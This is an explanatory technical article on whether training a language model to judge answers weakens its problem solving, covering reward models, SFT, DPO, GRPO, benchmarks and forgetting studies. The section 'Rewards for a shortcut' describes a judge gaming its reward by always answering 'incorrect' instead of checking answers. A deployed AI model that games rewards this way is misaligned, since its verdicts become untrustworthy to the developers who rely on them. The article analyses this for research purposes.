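# Does training a language model to judge answers weaken its ability to solve problems?

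## What a judge model is and how it is trained

A judge model is a language model trained to grade, compare or check answers written by people or other models. It receives a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict such as "correct", "A is better" or a score. Developers use judge models to compare AI systems, select training data, and supply the rewards in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces its own outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

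Judge models are appealing in large part because they cost less than human labelers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that as of 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Any capable language model can grade answers if the prompt tells it how. Lambert thinks this is enough for most developers, except in work that depends on private information, because the leading models have already been trained extensively for the task. Others prefer to train their own judge. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, point out that relying on a company's model raises privacy concerns and makes evaluations hard to reproduce.

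Training a model to judge answers may weaken its ability to solve problems, in mathematics for example, though, because the training changes weights that both activities use. Researchers call this forgetting, in which later training on one task damages an earlier ability at another. An obvious precaution is to add ordinary problems with worked answers to the training data. Most developers have not checked whether they need it, since, as *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes, they usually test judge models only on judging.

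### Scores and written assessments

When a judge's ratings steer the training of another model, the judge goes by the name of reward model. A scalar reward model outputs a single number. To build one, a developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into a score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a mark on the better one. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, the standard assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

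$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the answers marked as better tend to score higher. The trained model outputs a number and no text, so nobody expects it to solve problems.

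A generative reward model writes out its assessment as text and ends with a verdict. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt that tells the model to compare two answers, explain briefly, ignore their order and length, and finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of this kind and also a variant that outputs only the symbol for the winner. Both kinds still produce text, so a user can give them mathematics problems instead of pairs of answers and measure whether the training has weakened their ability to solve them.

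A generative judge has an advantage in evaluation because a person can read its reasons. Either design can be used to choose training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists data filtering as one use of reward models. Another is best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Yu and colleagues had their judge pick the better answer in each of many pairs, then trained another model on those choices.

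Reinforcement learning is more awkward because the training algorithm needs a number for every answer. A scalar model supplies one directly, but the developer has to convert a generative model's judgment into one. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which the judge compares the new answer with a reference answer from the same model, and the probability it gives to "the new one is better" is used as the reward. *RRC* instead proposes comparing the answers in a group with one another and rewarding each by its number of wins.

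### One problem, three training examples

The answer to the question "How many positive divisors does 72 have?" is 12. A developer who knows this can make three quite different training examples from the question.

| Task | Input | Target output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | The question alone | "72 = 2³ × 3². A divisor contains from zero to three 2s and from zero to two 3s, which leaves 4 × 3 = 12 choices. Answer: 12." | 1 if the final number is 12, otherwise 0 |
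| Judge one answer | The question, plus this answer: "72 = 2³ × 3², so there are 3 × 2 = 6 divisors." | "The factorisation is right, but the count leaves out divisors with no 2s or no 3s. It should be 4 × 3 = 12. Verdict: incorrect." | 1 if the verdict is "incorrect", otherwise 0 |
| Compare two answers | The question, plus answer A (the faulty one, giving 6) and answer B (a sound one, giving 12) | "A multiplies the exponents without adding one to each. B adds one and gets 12, which is right. Verdict: B is better." | 1 if the verdict is "B is better", otherwise 0 |

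The solving example is non-judging data because the model receives only a question and must answer it. It is also "reasoning" data because a program can check the answer. A request to explain opportunity cost would be "general" data because it has no answer to check. The other two rows are judging data. Mixed data means a training set that contains both judging and non-judging examples in a stated proportion.

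Nobody had to label the judging examples by hand, because the reference answer determines which verdict is right. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used this principle to build *JudgeBench*, a test for judges. They sampled several answers to each question from one strong model, checked them against the reference, dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for the remaining questions. Because both answers come from the same model, their style is similar, so a judge cannot rely on style to pick the right one. Libra-RM, a generative reward model, is also trained on judging data made from problems with checkable answers.

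### Learning from written judgments

Researchers first made judge models by prompting, then by supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and more recently by reinforcement learning, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes. Many recipes use more than one of these methods, one after another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model imitate given outputs. It uses the "target output" column of the table and ignores the rewards. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

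$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here x is the input, y is the target output, and D is the training set. A token is a word or part of a word, and π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the target's next token, given x and the target's earlier tokens. For a judging example, x contains the question and its answers, and y is the full written judgment. The verdict is only the last few tokens of y, and the loss counts each of them no more than any other token in y.

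The judgments used for training can come from another model or from the model being trained. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write them and kept those that picked the right answer whichever of the two answers came first. In one of their variants, Mahan and colleagues sampled judgments from the model they were training and kept those with a correct verdict. Generating several outputs and keeping only those that end correctly is called rejection sampling.

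Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, learns from pairs of outputs. In judge training the pair is easy to mistake. It does not consist of the two answers under comparison but of two written judgments of them, j⁺ with the right verdict and j⁻ with the wrong one:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

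The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was before this training stage, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from it. The loss falls when the right judgment gains probability relative to the wrong one, so it can fall even while both become less likely. Both Yu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues add an SFT term on the right judgment, which helps keep that judgment from becoming less likely.

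### Learning from verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no target text. The model writes its own outputs, a program extracts the final answer or verdict from each, and a rule turns the result into a reward. For judging, the rule in its plainest form is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict in } y \text{ matches the label for } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

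*Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) uses exactly this reward to train a model that labels mathematical statements true or false. Huang and colleagues also subtract 0.5 for output in the wrong format and add a term for how strongly the model prefers one answer. In every version, the program checks the verdict but not the reasoning before it.

The algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the weights is usually group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compares a model's outputs with one another. Suppose the model writes eight judgments of the faulty solution above and six of them end in "incorrect". The average reward is 0.75. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, so every right judgment gets +0.58 and every wrong one −1.73. The update then makes the tokens of the right judgments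 more probable and those of the wrong judgments less probable. If all eight verdicts agree, the differences are zero and the rewards from that example don't change the weights. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average instead.

Nothing in the reward stops the model from drifting far from where it began, so many recipes subtract a KL penalty. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the resulting objective in compact form. For each input, training maximises

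$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average, over outputs the current model writes, of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows when the current model favours text that the reference model finds unlikely. The weight β sets the price of moving away. Cheng and colleagues chose 0.001, which they themselves describe as low, and Lambert lists several recipes for reasoning models that drop the penalty altogether. The training inputs also limit its reach. If they are all judging examples, the penalty acts directly on what the model writes as a judge, and only indirectly on what it would write when given a problem to solve.

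### Comparing before and after

Solving ability means accuracy when the model must produce the answer itself. Let S(M) be the solving ability of model M on some test, M₀ the starting model and M_J the same model after judge training. The change in solving ability is S(M_J) − S(M₀), and a negative value is a loss. Both models need the same test questions, number of attempts and length limit. Cheng and colleagues gave both models the same 30 competition problems, with four attempts at each and a limit of 32,768 tokens. They scored the results twice, once counting attempts that hit the limit before reaching an answer as wrong and once leaving them out of the average. The choice matters when one model hits the limit more often than the other.

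Some published comparisons take a different form. Yu and colleagues trained their judge from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a model without assistant training, and compared its general abilities with those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the version that Qwen's developers trained as an assistant. This shows how the judge compares with an ordinary assistant, but it does not isolate the effect of the judging data, since the two models differ in all their training after the base.

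Studying mixed data requires one more model, M_X, trained from M₀ on judging and non-judging examples together. M_X can be compared with M_J on both S and judging ability, since a mixture could improve one without improving the other.

The same benchmarks recur in these comparisons. Five test solving or the following of instructions:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard high-school competition. Each year's set, as *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes the 2024 one, has two papers of 15 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.
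- GPQA measures graduate-level science with multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are difficult to answer by searching the web.
- MMLU-Pro measures college-level knowledge and reasoning. Tan and colleagues count 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each.
- LiveCodeBench measures programming on problems from coding contests, chosen to keep out those a model may have met in training.
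- IFEval measures whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.

Two more test judging:

- *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a judge prefers the better of two answers, over prompts in chat, reasoning and safety. In the harder successor by Malik and colleagues, most questions require the judge to find the one good answer among four.
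- JudgeBench measures whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one, on 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error.

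## Why a judge needs to be able to solve problems

If a model only grades answers, whether a lower AIME score does any harm depends on how the model grades. Some ways of grading require being able to solve the problem, while others hardly use that ability.

### Routes to a verdict

One way to grade the answer 6 to the earlier question about the divisors of 72 is to solve the problem, get 12, and reject 6 because it differs. This method depends entirely on the judge's ability to solve the problem. A judge that also gets 6 will accept the wrong answer, and one that gets 10 would reject even a correct 12.

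A judge can also check the candidate's steps one by one. To spot the mistake behind the 6, it has to know the rule for counting divisors, but it doesn't have to think of using the rule, because the candidate has already chosen the method. Checking steps therefore requires much of the knowledge that solving does, but less search.

If the developer supplies the reference answer, the judge only has to compare two answers, such as 6 and 12. This takes very little mathematics, though the judge still needs some skill when the same answer can be written in several forms or when the reference is a page of reasoning. A judge can also go by surface features, preferring answers that are longer or sound more confident. This takes no problem-solving ability, but it works only as long as right answers tend to look different from wrong ones.

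### The cost of a weaker solver

Suppose a judge always solves the problem and compares answers. It finds the right answer with probability p, and it accepts a candidate whose final answer matches its own. If judge and candidate are both wrong, their answers coincide with probability q. The judge then accepts a right candidate with probability p, and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)q. On a balanced set, with as many right candidates as wrong ones, its accuracy is

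$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p + 1 - (1-p)\,q\,\big]$$

With q = 0.2, a judge that solves 90% of the problems gives the right verdict 94% of the time, and one that solves 60% does so 76% of the time. Each percentage-point drop in problems solved lowers judging accuracy by 0.6 points. The same formula holds when the judge compares a right answer with a wrong one, provided it picks whichever matches its own answer and chooses at random if neither does.

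The value of q varies a great deal. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers coincide, so q is 1 and judging accuracy falls to p. On a question with a numerical answer, q may be close to zero, unless there is a tempting mistake such as the 6 above. When the judge model wrote the candidate itself, q is probably higher, since the model will tend to repeat its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer in 64% of pairs written by GPT-4o but in only 45% of pairs it had written itself. Part of that drop comes from a lower p, because their method keeps only questions that the writing model sometimes gets wrong.

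The formula also assumes that p is the same whether the candidate is right or wrong, but in practice both models tend to fail on hard questions. This can raise the judge's accuracy, because a judge that gets the answer wrong still rejects most wrong candidates. If it solves 75% of the questions where the candidate is right and 45% of the others, its accuracy is 82% instead of 76%. An unbalanced set can lower its accuracy. For example, when nine in ten candidates are right, the judge with p = 0.6 drops to 63%. The calculation also works only for questions with a final answer that can be matched, which excludes proofs, essays and computer programs.

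### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

The most direct evidence comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,200 answers by six language models to 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote most of the questions, and the rest came from an existing set of mathematics and reasoning problems. Human experts marked every answer. Five of the six models then served as judges, and the experts' marks also showed which questions each judge had answered correctly. The table gives the agreement between judge and experts, measured by Cohen's κ, when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

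| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

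On the questions a judge gets wrong, a correct reference answer brings agreement back to a high level (last column). The judges therefore graded these questions poorly mostly because they lacked the answer, rather than because the questions are harder for anyone to grade.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, reach a different conclusion from Krumdick's. They had 11 models judge answers by three mostly weaker models, one answer at a time, on 21 tasks. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 on questions it had solved and 33 on the others. F1 rewards a judge for accepting right answers, and it falls almost automatically where right answers are rare. Weaker models usually fail the questions a strong judge can't solve, so the gap is not clear evidence for Krumdick's conclusion, though it appears to support it.

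To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues held the correctness of the candidate answer fixed and computed the correlation, question by question, between solving correctly and judging correctly. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and it never reached 0.5. They infer that a model's judging ability is largely independent of its solving ability.

That seems too strong, because correlations between two yes-or-no outcomes can look small even when the difference behind them is large. If a model solves 70% of the questions and judges correctly on 85% of those but only 65% of the rest, the correlation is about 0.23. Still, a judge that always solved the question and compared answers, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, would show a correlation above 0.7. The reported correlations are lower, so these models evidently don't work that way unless they are made to. When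 Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro, this improved the verdicts of models that solved more than half of the questions and worsened those of the others, because their reference answers were often wrong.

The direction of judges' errors also suggests that they don't simply solve the problem and compare answers. A judge that did so, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, would reject 40% of right answers and accept only 8% of wrong ones. Real judges tend to err in the other direction. All 11 models in the study by Lin and colleagues called too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. *Judging the Judges* (2024) likewise found that the ability to reject wrong answers drops off quickly in weaker judges. A judge that looks for mistakes and accepts the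 answer if it finds none would be expected to err this way. If judges work like this, losing solving ability would mainly make them accept more wrong answers, and training would reinforce those answers if the judge supplied the rewards.

Tan and colleagues compared solving and judging on JudgeBench itself, by giving four models the questions behind the pairs:

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
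|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the models' solving and judging abilities are close, and Tan and colleagues call them highly correlated. But the comparison covers only four models, and the judging prompt told each model to write its own answer first, which makes judging depend on solving. The differences between subjects are more informative. In coding, every model solved better than it judged. Two correct programs can look very different, so a judge that has written a good program still can't tell whether another program is correct by comparing the two.

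All of this evidence is correlational. A stronger test would change a model's ability to solve problems and measure whether its judging changes too. Developers do roughly this when they add reasoning problems to judge training.

### Questions outside the training set

Training on verdicts might make up for weak solving if the judge learned a general skill of telling right answers from wrong ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such training carries over. Three models were trained to compare answers, using judgments written by GPT-4o, and then judged new answers both to questions that had appeared in training and to questions that had not. As on JudgeBench, the judge had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders.

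Before training, Mistral-24B scored 38% on both the familiar and the new competition-style mathematics questions, so the two groups were about equally hard. After training with both SFT and DPO on answers from strong models, it scored 81% on the familiar questions and 71% on the new ones, so its gain on the new questions was about three quarters as large. Nearly all the other judges also did worse on new questions than on familiar ones, though the gap was usually smaller after SFT alone.

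A plausible explanation is that the judge had learned the answers to its training questions and could check responses against them, but had to work out the answers to new questions itself. Singh and colleagues did not measure the judge's ability to solve problems, so this is a guess. The judge may instead have learned which mistakes are typical of each training question.

New answers can reduce a judge's accuracy, as new questions can. In every setting that Singh and colleagues tried, judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers. Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped, raising one 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on them from 55% to 59%. A developer who wants to grade newer models on new questions therefore can't rely on the accuracy a judge shows on familiar material.

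### Judging without solving

There is a good case that a judge can do without much solving ability, because checking is sometimes far easier than solving. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 gives 8,633. In JudgeBench's mathematics results, all four models judged better than they solved, but this supports the case less than it seems to, because a judge that chooses between two answers can be right by luck. With GPT-4o's solving rate of 58.9% and q = 0.2, the solve-and-compare formula gives 75%, the same as GPT-4o's actual judging accuracy.

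Trained judges offer better evidence that judging can probably improve to some extent without better problem-solving. Tan and colleagues report that a judge fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B scored 53% on JudgeBench, against 41% for the original model with a prompt. A scalar reward model built on the same model reached 62%, although the scoring favours it because it can't contradict itself when the order of the answers changes. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time. It seems unlikely that preference data made these models much better at mathematics or programming.

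A reference answer helps a judge more. *No Free Labels* shows this for questions the judge got wrong. With a human reference, the small Qwen 2.5 7B even judged better than GPT-4o did without one. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had earlier reported that models could judge accurately with a reference after failing the question themselves. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters the reference along with each candidate solution. The best, Phi-4, agreed with an automatic check 89.6% of the time when it could write only ten tokens, too few to solve the problem. On mathematics, these short verdicts were more accurate than long reasoning for 8 of the 13 models tested both ways. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because one of the two models that wrote the solutions gets 95% of the grade-school mathematics problems right, so a judge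 that accepted all of that model's solutions to them would score 95%.

Proofs are harder to judge, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement using a version of κ that penalises large grade differences more heavily. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best of 14 models reached 0.53. Supplying both raised agreement by 0.06 on average, but no model reached 0.70, and some smaller models did worse because they couldn't follow the reference.

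Ospanov and colleagues also fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on synthetic graded proofs. Its agreement with the assigned grades rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the reference and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it had neither. The model apparently learned to apply a marking scheme, which helped little when it had to work out the proof itself.

A reference answer can substitute for solving the problem only if it is correct. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references with deliberate errors, agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference. Errors also occur in practice. Of the 40 model-written references in the existing problem set they used, 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Some judges overruled a wrong reference and graded the answer correctly, but a judge can also go wrong by trusting its own knowledge over a good reference,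 a problem that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines.

Good references take work. The financial professionals needed about an hour to write and check each question with its answer. Experts can instead verify a model's answer, and in the same study verified GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as human ones, with agreement of 0.61 against 0.69. Olympiad organisers write solutions and marking schemes anyway, but Ospanov and colleagues point out that nobody has them for a new theorem under peer review. When the reference is a single number, a simple program can often make the comparison, so references are easiest to get for the problems where a judge model is least useful.

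## How training on verdicts can weaken problem solving

Suppose a developer trains a model to judge answers, then asks it how many positive divisors 72 has, and the grading program marks the reply wrong. The model may have lost the ability to solve the problem, the habit of reasoning before it answers, or only the habit of using the format the program requires. Any of these losses can lower a benchmark score, but a few follow-up tests can distinguish them.

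| What the model has lost | Its reply to the divisor question | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | It factorises 72, multiplies 3 × 2 and answers 6 | It still answers 6 in most of many attempts, with full working |
| Reasoning habit | It answers "6" with no working | It gets 12 when the prompt makes it reason first |
| Format | It works out 12, then ends with "Verdict: correct" | A person who reads the reply finds the right answer in it |

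Training a model to judge answers could weaken its problem solving by changing weights that solving depends on, narrowing the range of what it writes, teaching it to skip its reasoning, or rewarding a shortcut. The experiments below trained models on tasks other than judging, such as chemistry questions and arithmetic puzzles, so applying their results to judges is an inference.

### Weights pulled towards judging

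Because judging and solving share weights, an update that makes a right verdict more probable also changes what the model writes when it has to solve a problem. An example with a single weight θ shows how this can do harm. It is only an illustration, and real loss curves are unknown. Let

$$L_{\text{judge}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{solve}}(\theta) = 2\theta^2$$

and let training start at θ = 0, where the solving loss is zero and the judging loss is 0.5. Judging data alone moves θ to 1. The judging loss falls to zero and the solving loss rises to 2. If a share s of the training data consists of solving problems, training instead minimises

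$$(1-s)\,L_{\text{judge}}(\theta) + s\,L_{\text{solve}}(\theta), \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad \theta = \frac{1-s}{1+3s}$$

A 20% share gives θ = 0.5, with a solving loss of 0.5 and a judging loss of 0.125. The mixture avoids three quarters of the damage to solving and loses a quarter of the improvement in judging. It works this well only because the solving curve is four times as steep as the judging curve. If the solving loss were θ²/2, the same 20% would give θ = 0.8 and avoid only 36% of the damage. A developer therefore has to find the right proportion by experiment.

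The conflict disappears if both tasks have the same optimum. With a solving loss of 2(θ − 1)², training on judging data alone would move θ to 1 and cut the solving loss from 2 to zero. A shared optimum is plausible, because a model that learns to spot the mistake behind the answer 6 may well get better at counting divisors.

Real models have billions of weights, and usually many settings of them judge equally well. An example with two weights shows how training on judging alone can settle on a setting that harms solving. Let the judging loss be (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)²/2 and the solving loss 2θ₁², and start with both weights at zero. Training only on judging data moves both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5), which raises the solving loss from 0 to 0.5. At (0, 1), both losses are zero, and adding any share of solving data leads there if training lasts long enough. Judging data can therefore damage solving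 even when the same weights can be best for both tasks, because the judging loss is just as low at settings that harm solving.

If this mechanism is at work, accuracy should fall even when the model reasons at length and answers in the right format. A more direct check compares each training update with the direction in weight space that raises the loss on the old task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this with a small image classifier in *RL's Razor*. Updates that changed the classifier's outputs more on the new task also tended to point more in the direction that raises the old task's loss. The distance the weights moved predicted forgetting poorly. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting.

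### Replies that turn into verdicts

Thousands of judging examples end in the same few phrases. A model trained on them may start to write those phrases where they don't belong, even though its knowledge is intact. If so, its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, should fall while its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stays steady. This is because IFEval requires an exact form of reply, whereas MMLU-Pro needs only a letter. Accuracy should also recover once the prompt shows the expected form.

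*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, using solutions written by a larger model. Before training, the model's replies to ordinary chat requests won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's. Afterwards they won none. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. Two passes through 10,000 puzzles are unlikely to erase all of a model's ability to handle ordinary requests, so most of the drop probably comes from a change in the form of the replies, although the experiment didn't separate this from lost ability. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored "forgotten" abilities.

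Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show mathematically how an intact ability can vanish from a model's output. Their model produces the old kind of output with probability β and the new kind with probability 1 − β. If training imitates new outputs only, and the two kinds don't overlap, the loss contains the term

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

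which is smallest at β = 0. Training therefore drives the old behaviour out completely, even if the model could still perform it perfectly. If a share λ of the training examples shows the old behaviour, β settles at λ instead.

This model leaves out the prompt. A real language model's prompt indicates whether to judge or to solve, so verdicts will appear in its solutions only if training on judging prompts also changes how it responds to solving prompts. Some such change seems likely when the judging data is very uniform, and the CompassJudger-1 paper reports overfitting with verdict-only data.

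Format training can also damage the skill itself. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a linear classifier whose training labels are all correct but also carry a preferred style of answer. Fitting the style can shift the boundary between the classes, so the classifier makes mistakes on inputs it used to classify correctly. The proof covers only single-token answers, so its setting is much closer to a bare verdict than to a written judgment.

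### Answers without reasoning

Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, at length between special markers before they answer. Ordinary training data has no traces, and a model fine-tuned on it can learn to leave them out. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The target responses contained an explanation and an answer but no trace. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, grade-school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark) and programming. They recorded overall accuracy, the share of replies with a complete and non-empty trace, and accuracy among those replies.

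By the end of training, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B wrote no valid traces on chemistry questions, yet their accuracy there had risen to between 50% and 57%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. On GSM8K, Nemotron-7B kept nearly all its traces, but one version of Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of the problems. Its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% on the problems with a valid trace, which implies about 53% on the rest (0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 53 = 80). These results fit a model that stopped writing out its reasoning much better than one that lost the ability to solve the problems. However, the gap between 98% and 53% overstates the benefit of reasoning if the model tended to skip it on harder problems.

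A small formatting choice, whether to mark the missing trace in the training text with an empty block or leave the block out, had large effects. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces on all GSM8K problems when trained with empty blocks, but on only 58% when trained without them. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 80% and 45% respectively, while Qwen3-8B did better without the blocks. Twist and colleagues then kept the empty block in the text but excluded it from the loss, so that training no longer rewarded the model for leaving it empty. With this change, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept most of their traces in mathematics and programming, with little change in accuracy. Olmo-3-7B still had valid traces on only 69% of GSM8K problems, mainly because its traces broke off before the end.

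Fine-tuning a reasoning model on bare verdicts gives it the same signal. Adding written critiques may not prevent the loss, because the chemistry targets also contained explanations. It is harder to predict how far the habit of skipping the trace would spread from judging to solving. The collapse was generally worst on the kind of question used in training. A judging prompt looks different from a plain mathematics problem, which may limit the spread, but it also contains such a problem, which may encourage it.

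Telling the model to reason doesn't always restore its accuracy. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly on medical and common-sense questions with answers but no reasoning steps. All three models then did worse on GSM8K math problems than before, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Losses were generally larger in the smallest model, which often wrote poor steps. Losing the habit of reasoning step by step can't explain these results, because the prompt told the models to do it.

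Reinforcement learning can shorten a model's reasoning even though it has no target text that could teach the model to skip it. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming, mathematics or common-sense questions with a reward for the final answer. The models' reasoning grew longer at first, then shortened as accuracy levelled off. Once it began to shorten, accuracy on tasks left out of training dropped quickly. The shorter reasoning may not have caused this drop, since both changes came late in training. If it did, training on judging could be risky, because a model can often choose correctly between two verdicts with very little reasoning.

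### Rewards for a shortcut

The reward in RLVR depends only on the verdict, so a model can earn it without checking the answer. If 70% of the candidate answers in the training set are wrong, a model that always replies "incorrect" gets an average reward of 0.70, while one that checks each answer and is right 65% of the time gets 0.65. Training then favours always replying "incorrect" over imperfect checking.

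GRPO can also make this shortcut hard to unlearn, because once the model calls a sound solution "incorrect" in every sampled judgment, that solution no longer provides a signal to correct it. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, in which a model can drift until it no longer produces even occasional successes to reinforce. A KL penalty might still pull the model back. Balancing the number of right and wrong candidates removes this shortcut, but not others, such as judging by length.

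Such a shortcut could harm problem solving in two ways. Careful reasoning no longer earns any extra reward, so nothing in training maintains it. The model may also begin to doubt its own work, so that it rejects a correct step, starts again, and reaches the length limit without an answer. Euston (Cheng et al.) discusses a scepticism shortcut of this kind.

A developer can detect scepticism by measuring accuracy on right and wrong candidates separately. A sceptical judge correctly rejects most wrong candidates but also rejects many right ones. Lin and colleagues found the opposite bias, leniency, in untrained judges. If the scepticism has spread to solving, the model's solutions should become longer, and the model should more often reach a correct answer and then abandon it.

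### The model's own text and other models' text

How much a model forgets also depends on the source of its training text. Training is off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere, as when a judge model learns to imitate GPT-4o's judgments. It is on-policy when the current version of the model generates the text, as in reinforcement learning.

On-policy training might do less damage because it can keep the model closer to its original distribution. If a model reaches the right verdict 60% of the time and only its judgments with right verdicts are kept, the distribution of those judgments has a KL divergence from the original model of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, however long the judgments are. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution with only right verdicts has a lower KL divergence from the original model. When the model imitates someone else's text, however, differences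 add up over every token. If each token of a 200-token judgment has a log-probability that is on average 0.5 lower under the original model than under the model that wrote it, the divergence is 100. Most of this comes from wording and layout rather than the verdict.

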